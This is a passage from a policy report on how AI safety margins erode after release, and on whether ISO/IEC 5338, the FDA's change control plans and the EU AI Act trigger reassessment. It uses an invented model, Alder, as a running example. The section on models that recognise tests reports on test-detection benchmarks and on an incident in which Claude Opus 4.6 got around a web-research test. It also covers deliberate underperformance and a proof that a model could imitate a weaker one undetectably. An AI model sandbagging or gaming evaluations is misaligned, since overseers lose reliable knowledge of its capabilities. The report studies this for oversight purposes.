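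The policy also had a fallback that needed no estimate of future gains. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and apply stronger safeguards. Several companies made similar decisions in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that these companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

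The fallback works best when the developer keeps control of the model. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that releasing the weights might make the required safeguard tests difficult or impossible to pass, because fine-tuning can probably remove safeguards easily.

### What happened when Anthropic tried a margin

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", which left room for a model to be scaled up before it reached a dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and reported that, in one domain, the evaluations had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026). The company explained that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought that the risk was minimal at the time but that quantitative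 predictions might become necessary later.

The review also found that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, and began tracking such gaps systematically.

The two shortcomings make each other worse. Davidson and colleagues estimated that each of these techniques could improve results on some tests more than a sixfold increase in training compute would. Those estimates came from older models and different tasks, so Anthropic's scores may not have been wrong by that much. Still, the estimates show that leaving out a single familiar technique can use up a buffer of this size before outsiders have access to the model.

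Anthropic disclosed these problems itself, and other companies may have had similar ones without publishing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition, so nobody could check how close a model was to them. The scores cover written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

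### Forecasting gains after release

Setting the right margin requires forecasting how much a model will improve. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to make such a forecast. They started from the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues had calculated for individual techniques, and extended the analysis to estimate how the gains grow over time. The results were "very rough estimates", and they warned that these involved a lot of guesswork. Their main conclusion was that the existing data were insufficient and that better forecasts would need new experiments.

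One of their priorities was to find out how well different enhancements combine. Suppose that three new techniques each improve a model as much as five times the training compute would. If the gains multiply, the combined improvement is equivalent to 125 times the compute. If the techniques all fix the same weakness, it may stay close to five times. A developer could therefore measure each technique perfectly and still not know which margin to choose.

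Eli and Joel also wanted to measure gains directly on tests of dangerous capabilities, since the average gain on ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to gains in biology or hacking.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also included forecasts, but described them as informal. Staff estimated how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks in the next round of tests. Anthropic hoped to make these forecasts reliable enough to use in judging risk. In the meantime, the policy used calendar months to track accumulated improvements because the company had no metric for their effect.

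A developer's own updates should be easier to predict. The EU code asks companies to describe the techniques they intend to use to develop a model further over the next six months and how future versions may differ, but no one has comparable information about what outsiders will do.

### When the tests become too easy

A margin also requires a test with enough hard tasks. If a model completes nearly every task, the test can't show how much more it could do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR researcher, describes this problem in testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 60 hours. The interval was wide because only about a dozen tasks in the set remained difficult for the best models.

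Anthropic had a similar difficulty with one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 reached the top of the relevant tests. According to the post, Anthropic based its decision that the model had not crossed the threshold on a survey of 16 of its researchers. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

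Harder tests would help, but they are slow and expensive to make. According to the post, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The post predicts that, at the current rate of progress, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models by mid-2027. This is one researcher's prediction, and it concerns only fixed benchmarks. The alternatives in the post include controlled studies of how much a model helps people, surveys of experts, and outside auditors with access to company information.

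### Models that recognise tests

Everything so far assumes that the model does its best in the test. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each, and models have become better at telling them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish the two in 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each family of closed models, the newest did best.

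Li and colleagues measured an ability but did not test whether models act on it. They asked each model directly, which may prompt a suspicion that would not otherwise arise. The writing style of the model that produced each transcript also affected the answers, and the researchers had to correct for this.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was taking a particular web-research test and got around the measurement. Recognizing the test could have inflated the model's score, which would make a developer too cautious. A safety margin can be too small when a model does worse on a test than it could, because the developer then underestimates its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed such underperformance in experiments, and conclude that dangerous capabilities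 could go undetected before release.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why testers can't fully rule out hidden abilities. Testers can judge only the differences they can perceive. A model that perceives all of those differences and more can ignore the extra ones and answer as a weaker model would. A model that misses a difference can't pretend to see it, so a thorough test will expose the weakness. A test can therefore prove that a model has at least a certain ability to distinguish things, but never that it has no more. If the imitation is exact, no test of behaviour alone will reveal it, however much effort goes into elicitation.

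The proof shows what is possible in principle, assuming that the model knows how its tester perceives the answers and can work out a perfect imitation. Mahran does not claim that current models do this. But a developer that argues from test scores alone that a model lacks an ability must also assume that the model cooperated. Adding a larger margin to the score is a poor substitute for that assumption, because deliberate underperformance has no typical size.

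### Does a strong effort before release capture most of the gains?

Defenders of one-time testing can reply that a well-funded developer will find most of the capabilities that outsiders would find soon after release. The developer has the weights, its own training software and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. METR made a cautious form of this argument in its protocol, writing that if a developer's team can't elicit much greater capabilities in a month, this is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort.

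The experiments with GPT-4 and gpt-oss support the reply, because extra work on models that already had competent post-training produced no dramatic general improvement. AISI's results on token budgets also partly support it, because a developer can easily buy, before release, the computation its customers might buy later. Some of the elicitation gap comes from testers' habits, and a bigger budget would close that part.

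METR gave two reasons for caution. The team might be unlucky and miss a simple trick, and general progress in building agents could later make it much easier to improve the model, even if doing so would take a large effort today. A bigger testing budget before release helps with the first problem but not the second, because the developer cannot test techniques that have not been invented yet.

Testers also have less time than outsiders. METR designed its protocol to take about a month. The EU code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most risks, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a target of about a month. Outsiders can keep trying for as long as the model is available, which is indefinitely if its weights have been downloaded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers whether developers should put in more effort than any attacker would. It judges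 this probably too conservative and a poor use of safety work, and leaves open how much effort is right.

The reply is therefore fairly convincing over a few months for a model that stays on the developer's servers, if the testing was thorough and the model performed as well as it could. It is much weaker for open weights or for a model that stays in use for years. In METR's units, a margin of half a level would last six months if later elicitation added one level a year, and three months if it added two. No one has a reliable figure for that rate. To measure it, developers would have to keep testing the same models after release, although a large enough margin was meant to make that testing unnecessary.

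## Where do the lifecycle stages fit foundation models, and where do they fail?

A safety margin runs out if a model stays in use for long enough, so someone has to reassess the model. ISO/IEC 5338 already contains processes for this. They suit foundation models better than their emphasis on ageing fraud detectors suggests, but they leave most decisions about when to reassess to the organisation.

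### What the standards already allow

ISO/IEC 5338 allows for work to continue after release. Stages can repeat and overlap, risk management is continuous, and configuration management records each new version. The quality management clause covers systematic assessment of performance throughout a system's life. Another process compares a project with its requirements "periodically and at major events".

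The committee also foresaw some of the difficulty with general models, writing that requirements can evolve as unseen situations arise in use. Stages can have entry and exit criteria, so a developer could require a fresh cybersecurity test before a model leaves the verification stage, and an auditor could check that the test was done.

A developer that reassessed its model after every update, new tool and published attack would easily conform to the standard, but a developer that did much less might conform too. Even the re-evaluation stage is vague about testing. In the comments that BIS collected on the Indian version, a reviewer noted that the life cycle diagram shows no verification at that stage and wanted the committee to add it.

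How much 5338 requires of a busy or reluctant organisation depends on five assumptions. Some are explicit, and others are implied only by the examples and remedies.

### Does the system have a stated purpose?

Validation requires something to check the system against. The vocabulary standard, as quoted in the final draft of ISO/IEC 5338, defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Engineers turn these objectives into requirements for the model, a step Van der Veer describes as clarifying the intended purpose, constraints, stakeholders and acceptance criteria. The imaginary bank had all of these for its fraud model.

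The developer of a foundation model has objectives too, but they are closer to "be useful for coding, research and office work". It can test some of the tasks these objectives cover, but customers will find thousands more. 5338 deals reasonably well with ordinary omissions like these. If users complain that the model handles spreadsheets badly, the developer adds a requirement, and the next version meets it.

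Dangerous capabilities don't produce complaints in the same way. A coding assistant that becomes able to break into networks has not failed any requirement, and it has probably improved on its coding tests. People who want to use it to break into networks have no reason to report the new ability.

A developer could close much of this gap without any change to the standard. It can write requirements as limits, for example that the model must not complete a particular simulated network attack within 50 million tokens, and check them whenever it checks its other requirements. This would conform to 5338, which leaves the content of requirements to the organisation. Making every developer do this would take new text, because a company that sets no limits can also conform at present. Neither voluntary limits nor required ones would help with a danger that nobody has thought of.

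### Does one organisation control the changes?

ISO/IEC 5338 lets several organisations share a process, and the committee designed parts of it for supply chains. But the standard relies on agreements between those organisations, so that each knows roughly what the others are doing.

The developer of a hosted model has agreements of this kind with its customers and could use them to require reports of major changes. A developer has no working relationship with most people who download open weights, or with a stranger who publishes a scaffold. Configuration management doesn't solve this problem, because an organisation can record only the changes it knows about.

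A company deploying a model also lacks information. It becomes accountable for the model's use but typically can't see the decisions made during development, as Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*. When the system behaves unexpectedly, the deployer may not know whether the developer tested for that behaviour.

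Existing clauses are enough where there is a contract. Otherwise, 5338 would need a new activity in which the developer looks for modifications and tools that others have published and decides whether they change its assessment. A conscientious developer could already do this as part of risk management, but it is easy to leave out because no engineering step depends on it.

### Is the thing assessed a system or a model?

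The committee had good reasons to write about systems. A model does nothing until software connects it to users, data and tools, and the harm it can do depends heavily on those connections. Van der Veer lists treating models as isolated assets among the common mistakes. ISO/IEC's draft amendment on generative AI keeps this emphasis by defining an AI model as a model used in an AI system.

Suppose that 3,000 companies build on one foundation model. Under 5338, each company validates its own system. A hotel chain checks whether its assistant books the right room, but has neither a reason nor the staff to test whether the underlying model can write malware. When the developer updates the model, all 3,000 systems change on the same day. Customers would repeat the same work 3,000 times if each tested the shared model, but if they all rely on the developer, it has to assess the model itself, including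 for uses it will never see. A skill that is harmless in the hotel assistant may matter a great deal in a system connected to a power company's network.

For a hosted model, interpreting 5338 broadly can solve most of this. The developer can treat the model and the software that serves it as an AI system in its own right, and the standard already lists testing the model before and after deployment among the steps of machine-learning work. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives the model's maker the separate role of "upstream developer", which makes it easier to assign the work.

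The lifecycle stages fit models with published weights less well. After release, the developer may not operate any system containing the model, in which case it has no production data to validate. It could keep testing its own copy, but 5338 would need new text to make that a clear duty. The standard would also need to connect the two levels of assessment, so that a company building a system learns what the developer tested, and the developer learns what kinds of tools people are connecting to the model.

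### Should monitoring look for decay?

5338 treats change after release mainly as "measurable potential decay", and van der Veer describes continuous validation as a way to see whether a model is going "stale".

The explanation that follows the phrase is more neutral because it refers to deviations, and a model that suddenly succeeds twice as often has deviated from its baseline. A monitoring team could set an upper alarm as well as a lower one for every score it tracks, with almost no extra work.

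An upper alarm would help only with tasks that people already give the model. If no customer attempts a network attack, the logs won't show how good the model has become at network attacks, and finding out requires a deliberate test. The bank did not have this problem, because the criminals supplied a steady stream of examples.

The remedy fits foundation models even less well than the measurement does. Retraining is right for a fraud model that has fallen behind changes in fraud. If a model has become too capable, its developer may need to restrict access, remove a tool, strengthen the safeguards, or document why the higher risk is acceptable. These decisions belong to risk management, but under the clause on continuous validation, the result goes to maintenance. Fixing this requires new text, though one sentence might be enough.

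### Does an unchanged model keep its risk level?

ISO/IEC 5338 partly rejects this assumption, because its continuous validation process also covers fixed models. But the reasons it gives for continuous validation are drift and technical faults, which make a model less reliable rather than reveal new capabilities.

The risk assessment for a foundation model may also need revising because people learn more about what the model can do, as AISI did by raising the token budget in its tests. Such a test wouldn't change the configuration record. The risk assessment might still state that the model can't do the newly solved tasks, and that would have been wrong since release.

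Interpreting the existing standards can address much of this problem. Risk management runs continuously, so an organisation can treat a new finding as a reason to reopen its assessment. ISO/IEC 42001's requirement to reassess at planned intervals and after significant changes also helps, although it is debatable whether a discovery counts as a significant change. A strict reader would say that nothing has changed, while a more generous one would include changes in what the organisation knows. ISO/IEC could settle this with a short note.

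Reviews at planned intervals avoid that argument, but they work only if the assessors test the model again. If they renew last year's conclusion because the version number hasn't changed, they will miss the finding. They need to try current prompts, scaffolds and token budgets on the old model, which is more work than "review" suggests.

### One model over a year

An invented model called Alder shows where these problems would arise. Its developer runs it on a hosted service and publishes the weights. The developer follows 5338 competently, monitors customers' success on everyday tasks, and repeats its full risk assessment every January. At release on 10 January, Alder completes 30% of a set of long software tasks, and the developer judges that the model adds little cybersecurity risk.

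On 3 March, the developer releases a post-training update to the model under the same name. Engineers verify the new version against its requirements, record it and deploy it. The new version scores higher on coding and office work. Engineers repeat the cybersecurity test only if the developer made it a requirement.

On 14 May, the developer gives Alder a tool for running code. The standard handles this event best. The tool is a new part of the system, so engineers have to specify it, integrate it and test the result, and the risk team has an obvious reason to consider what the model could do with it.

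On 22 July, a security company fine-tunes the downloaded weights on records of past attacks and publishes the new model. If the company follows 5338, its own processes apply. Alder's developer has no record of the change and receives no data from the new model.

On 9 September, a student publishes a scaffold that raises Alder's success rate on the long tasks from 30% to 60%, and many customers adopt it. Sessions on the hosted service get longer and succeed more often, and the monitoring team reports this as good news. The developer can't see what happens on copies of Alder that run elsewhere.

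On 18 November, a university laboratory reports that the March version of Alder can find serious flaws in software that controls factory equipment. The laboratory allowed the model more tokens than the developer's testers did, but used no new tool or scaffold. Alder's continuous validation scores are the same as the day before.

| Event | What would catch it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March: post-training update | Maintenance, verification and configuration management | Validation would miss a new dangerous capability unless a requirement sets a limit |
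| 14 May: code-running tool | Integration, verification, configuration management and risk management | Continuous validation, until customers use the tool |
| 22 July: outside fine-tune | The security company's own processes, if it follows the standard | The developer's configuration management and continuous validation |
| 9 September: public scaffold | Continuous validation on the hosted service, if it has an upper alarm | Configuration management and maintenance |
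| 18 November: newly found capability | Risk management, if someone reads the report and reopens the assessment | Configuration management, continuous validation and maintenance |

The update and the tool start the developer's processes automatically because the developer makes both changes. The fine-tune, the scaffold and the new finding start them only if somebody notices. Otherwise, the developer doesn't review them until the next January assessment, which comes 172 days after the fine-tune, 123 after the scaffold and 53 after the new finding. The developer could assess Alder every quarter instead, but neither 5338 nor 42001 sets the interval.

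Treating the events separately also makes the standard look better than it is, because someone will probably run the July model in the September scaffold with the November token budget. No organisation in the example has tested that combination, and each could reasonably regard it as someone else's system.

### Attempts to map the standards onto language models

Batzolis and colleagues built a life cycle specifically for large language models, using existing frameworks and security research. It has 32 stages in four layers: data, model, distribution and application. They started a new stage wherever there was a material change in who could attack, what was exposed or how an attacker could reach it. This produced 13 stages that earlier frameworks had not clearly separated. One covers updates after deployment, which often spread automatically without manual review. Another covers an agent's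 permissions, including which tools it can use.

This structure helps with two of Alder's events, the update and the code-running tool, because each has its own stage, but rising capability has none. Evaluation and attack testing happen in the model layer, before distribution. Of the 12 operational activities that support the whole life cycle, one is named for drift detection and none for capability gains, although the automated evaluation activity could include repeat tests.

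The team then assigned provisions from NIST's framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, but not ISO/IEC 5338, to the stages. Of the 11 provisions for data and model development, 10 shape decisions, such as which data to use. All 22 provisions that apply from the boundary between development and distribution onwards require evidence, such as documentation, logs and incident reports. An organisation can therefore produce a complete set of records after release without revisiting the decisions that determined what its model could do. The mapping rests on the team's reading of the provisions, and the team accepts that other analysts might place some differently.

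*Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar exercise for Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which set requirements for high-risk systems. It examines whether engineers could implement each requirement as written for a system built on a language model, and identifies seven gaps. Two of them, "continuous conformity" and "emergent risk", arise from separate assumptions in the article on risk management. The list is deliberately incomplete because it includes only gaps that current open-source tools can check. A broader review, *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), found that high-level principles often lack concrete methods for auditing emergent behaviour in frontier models.

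### Studies that looked for missing triggers

The most direct evidence of a missing trigger comes from military procurement. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the US Department of Defense's main route for buying software. They followed two hypothetical projects through the planning documents: an AI system that recommends targets from sensor data and a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They rated the guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

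For the AI system, the guidance was explicit on testing but partial on the other four concerns. On lifecycle management, it lacked a decision gate or trigger. A government memorandum on AI procurement supported monitoring, independent evaluation and performance standards for new versions. But officials had no baseline for detecting drift and no threshold for retraining. The core guidance also didn't tell them when a major model change needed a new authorisation. The same rules were sufficient for the flight planner.

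Lugo and Davis warn that officials might treat a material change to a model as an ordinary software update. They recommend that each program's support plan define triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and re-authorisation. The risk they describe is close to the problem with Alder's March update. Their recommendation would help less with the November finding, because the study, like 5338, concentrates on updates and declining performance.

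Only one of the two researchers had experience in defence procurement, so that researcher made all the ratings. The study used invented projects and covered only the planning phase. It shows what officials would find in the rules, but a competent program office might still write its own triggers.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) studied 480 real failures from 2020 to 2026, drawn from a public database. They used automated text analysis to look for signs that organisations had followed nine provisions on deployed systems. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Outsiders, such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators, detected 456 of the 480.

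Those figures don't show that 77.1% of the organisations broke the law. The EU adopted the Act only in June 2024, public reports rarely describe a company's internal monitoring, and the database probably underrepresents problems that companies found and fixed privately. Mumtaz and colleagues also report that organisations complied at least partly with the monitoring provision in 87.5% of internally detected incidents, against 5.3% of the others. Some of that difference comes from the method, which used how an incident was detected as evidence of monitoring.

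Even if the estimated share of problems detected by outsiders is too high, it suggests that a developer relying only on its own data would learn about many problems late. This supports adding a duty to collect and act on outside reports.

### Additions for generative AI

NIST published its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) in July 2024 as a companion to its risk framework. It covers 12 risks, including false statements that sound confident and help with chemical or biological weapons, and suggests actions for managing them. The list partly makes up for a foundation model's lack of a stated purpose, because it gives developers dangers to test for that no customer would put in a specification. But the profile is voluntary, and a list of risks does not by itself determine when a developer has to test again.

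ISO/IEC's draft amendment to the vocabulary standard describes one way to change a system without changing the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. According to the draft, this supplies new data "without the need to fine tune or retrain". The draft presents the technique as a way to add specialised knowledge and reduce false statements. It could easily also state that such a change can call for a new assessment.

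The amendment to the machine-learning framework, which would apply to 5338 automatically, is five pages long. ISO/IEC put it to a vote alongside the vocabulary amendment, with the European standards body CEN voting in parallel. The European versions of both amendments are due on the same day.

Another project has a more promising scope. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) would cover the sources of risk throughout a system's life cycle, the people exposed to them, and ways to analyse and control them. In October 2024, the committee opened a ballot on whether to start the project. Such guidance could recommend that organisations reopen a risk assessment when someone discovers a new capability, but conforming to 5338 would not require following it unless a later edition of 5338 said so.

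## Can changes be approved in advance, as they are for medical devices?

Under the lifecycle standards, an organisation mostly decides after each change whether to reassess. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer settle many of these decisions before the product goes on sale. The manufacturer writes a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without further permission, while other significant changes generally need a new submission.

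The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the first ones to 2020, before Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), gives the details.

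### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes and the performance the device should have after each. It also states whether software will make the change automatically, whether every device on the market will get it, and how often updates will come.
2. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass criteria in advance and links every planned change to a test.
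3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The FDA wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific, testable changes that keep the device within its intended use. Typical changes are retraining to improve accuracy, making the device compatible with more equipment, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. Changing the plan generally requires another submission.

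If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the law generally treats the device as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. By contrast, a developer that follows ISO/IEC 5338 could lower its own acceptance criteria after a disappointing test, and no regulator would have a copy of the old ones.

### An X-ray reader and its new scanners

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer has validated it on particular X-ray machines, and its plan covers retraining the software to catch more misplaced tubes and adding support for more machines. The FDA leaves the percentages blank, so suppose the plan requires the software to catch 90% of misplaced tubes, up from 85%.

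The manufacturer collects new images as the protocol requires, retrains the model and tests it on images not used in training. The new version catches 90%, and its results on the new machines are statistically equivalent to those on the old ones. The manufacturer updates the label, records the change and releases the new version without a submission.

It then uses the same images to train the software to spot pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one but still needs a new submission, because the FDA has never considered what happens when radiologists rely on the software for this condition.

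| Change to the X-ray reader | New submission? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining raises the share of misplaced tubes caught to 90% | No | The plan lists it, and it passed the agreed test |
| New X-ray machines give equivalent results | No | The plan lists it, and it passed the agreed test |
| Retraining reaches only 87%, and the manufacturer wants to release it anyway | Probably | The plan lists it, but it failed the agreed test |
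| Retraining reaches 90%, but the manufacturer had to establish the right answers by a different method | Yes | The plan lists it, but the manufacturer did not follow the protocol |
| The software also detects pneumothorax | Yes | The plan does not list it |

The fourth row borrows from the FDA's example of ventilator software, whose manufacturer could not use the reference standard it had promised.

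Another FDA example is closer to a capability that appears unexpectedly. A manufacturer retrains an intensive care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable. The new version performs no better on the planned measures, but the manufacturer notices that the monitor can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must make a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

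In this example, though, the manufacturer wants to advertise the new ability. A company has no such reason to announce a dangerous skill, so a trigger based on the company's claims about its product would miss it.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for *high-risk* systems, which are those whose intended purpose could affect people's safety or rights. Examples include software for hiring or medical diagnosis. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

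Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change, made after the system reaches the market or enters service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after any such modification. Under the same article, changes to systems that keep learning in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The two planned changes to the X-ray reader could therefore be exempt from a new assessment. Detecting pneumothorax would alter the intended purpose and require one.

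According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe its planned changes. This matters more than it would in the US, because for many high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to agree in advance that "regular retraining to improve accuracy" is precise enough.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set two start dates for these duties: 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses on its own list, such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Providers should check the text in force before relying on either pair of dates.

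Medical devices in the EU also fall under a separate regulation, which doesn't yet provide for change control plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices with a fixed model, which can lose accuracy through drift. The reform would add change control plans, but they would cover only changes that manufacturers can anticipate when they apply, which is often not possible for innovative devices.

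### How approved plans have worked

The FDA still authorises most AI devices without a plan for future changes. Of the 168 it authorised in 2024, 28 (about 17%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Of those 28, 15 were for radiology.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a lung disease, was updated under a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. This is good evidence that the procedure is workable for a tool that does one task with known right answers. Neither source shows whether devices with plans are safer than devices without them.

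Even a change that passes every test can mislead users. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that people learn over time when to trust a system, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. A radiologist might have learned that the X-ray reader misses tubes in one position and rarely errs elsewhere. After retraining, it may make fewer errors on average but make them in different cases. Under the AI Act, such a change can stay within the limits of the first assessment and require no new one. Because announcing every update would overload users, Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds above which a change is important enough to disclose.

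### What a plan could do for Alder

The invented foundation model Alder went through five events in a year, and a plan would have helped with two of them. The developer could have listed the March post-training update in advance, with a protocol that included a cybersecurity test and a maximum score. That test was optional under 5338. If the new version exceeded the maximum score, the update would fall outside the plan and need a full assessment. The developer could have handled the code-running tool in May the same way.

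The other three events were an outside company's fine-tune, a student's scaffold and a university's discovery about the existing model. The developer did not propose a change in any of them, so there was nothing to compare with the plan.

The FDA's guidance partly addresses later discoveries. It suggests that a protocol explain how the manufacturer will look for previously unknown risks after an update, how it will respond, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. Alder's developer could make similar commitments about how it handles outside reports, though a rollback would not change copies of Alder that had already been downloaded.

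The FDA could place pneumothorax outside the X-ray reader's plan because the device had a narrow intended use. A plan for a foundation model would have to rely on capability limits instead, like those a developer can already write into its requirements under 5338.

### When the supplier changes the model

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. In it, the FDA recognises that a device may change because the supplier of its foundation model has updated the model. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA wants to know how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such updates.

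The manufacturer would still have to prove that the finished device is safe, whoever made the model. To help, the FDA is considering voluntary master files, in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information for device makers to refer to. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services to device makers, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that a file could include commitments to notify manufacturers of updates. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

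AI companies currently disclose fairly little about how their models change after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on how well they document these changes. The average score was 44% of the maximum. All nine labelled their versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general model name currently referred to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the company's safety evaluation.

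One person scored the companies using public documents and standard access, and a co-author checked the evidence. The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still retest its models thoroughly in private. But a device maker can't build a change control plan on tests it never hears about. It can insist on a fixed version in its contract, which works until the supplier retires that version, or it can rerun its own tests every night, as Innolitics has suggested.

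Nightly tests no longer depend on anyone announcing a change. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA's quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes a design, while generative AI may drift without any distinct change. The discussion paper therefore mentions periodic retesting and regular reviews of real outputs by clinicians. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval if monitoring is closer afterwards. Lenz adds that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice, although earlier guidance allowed it.

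### Plans for whole classes of change

A defender of advance approval can reply that a plan need not name every change. The FDA already accepts this in a limited form. In its example of software that analyses skin lesions, the plan covers any smartphone or tablet whose camera meets a minimum specification, if the software passes a performance test on that device. The plan does not cover heat-sensing cameras. Similarly, an AI developer could get advance approval to add any tool that only retrieves documents, and submit each tool that runs code for separate review.

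*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a version of this for robots and other AI systems with bodies. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while a change to the system's body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may require a new evaluation. Newly discovered hazards count as relevant changes, so the proposal would cover a finding like the university's even though nobody had altered the model.

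Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for hosted models:

- If the provider changes a component, such as the system prompt, the available tools or the inference compute budget, it logs and discloses the change by a deadline.
- If the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, it updates the documentation.
- If capabilities or refusals shift beyond a threshold, or a new dangerous capability appears, it carries out a full re-evaluation.

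The thresholds are only illustrative, and a provider could tune its model to the fixed tests. Abraham and Bucknall leave open-weight models for future work.

Classes are harder to define for tools than for cameras. A specification can cover most of what matters about a camera, because the software only needs a good enough image. Two document-retrieval tools may match the same description even though one searches public web pages and the other searches a hospital's internal files. Tools also affect one another, so a search tool that is harmless alone may become dangerous when combined with one that sends email. Ten approved tools make 45 possible pairs. Approval by class can save paperwork, but the developer still has to test the tools together.

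Advance approval therefore depends on the tests used to check each update. Generative models are often given tasks that have no single correct answer, so developers may use another model to judge the output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a review of 49 healthcare studies that used such judges. Thirteen had no validation by human experts, and the rest used a median of three experts. The article proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge selects under an approved plan. Without this evaluation, a poor judge could pass a series of bad updates before a regulator reviewed the device again.

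A developer could also define a class for changes that other people make. Alder's plan might require the developer to repeat the cybersecurity test within two weeks if any public scaffold raises success on the long software tasks by more than 10 points. That rule would have applied to the September scaffold. It would differ from advance approval, because the developer would be promising to reassess after an event it doesn't control, and the regulator would not have approved the change.

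## Who must reassess a model that another company has modified?

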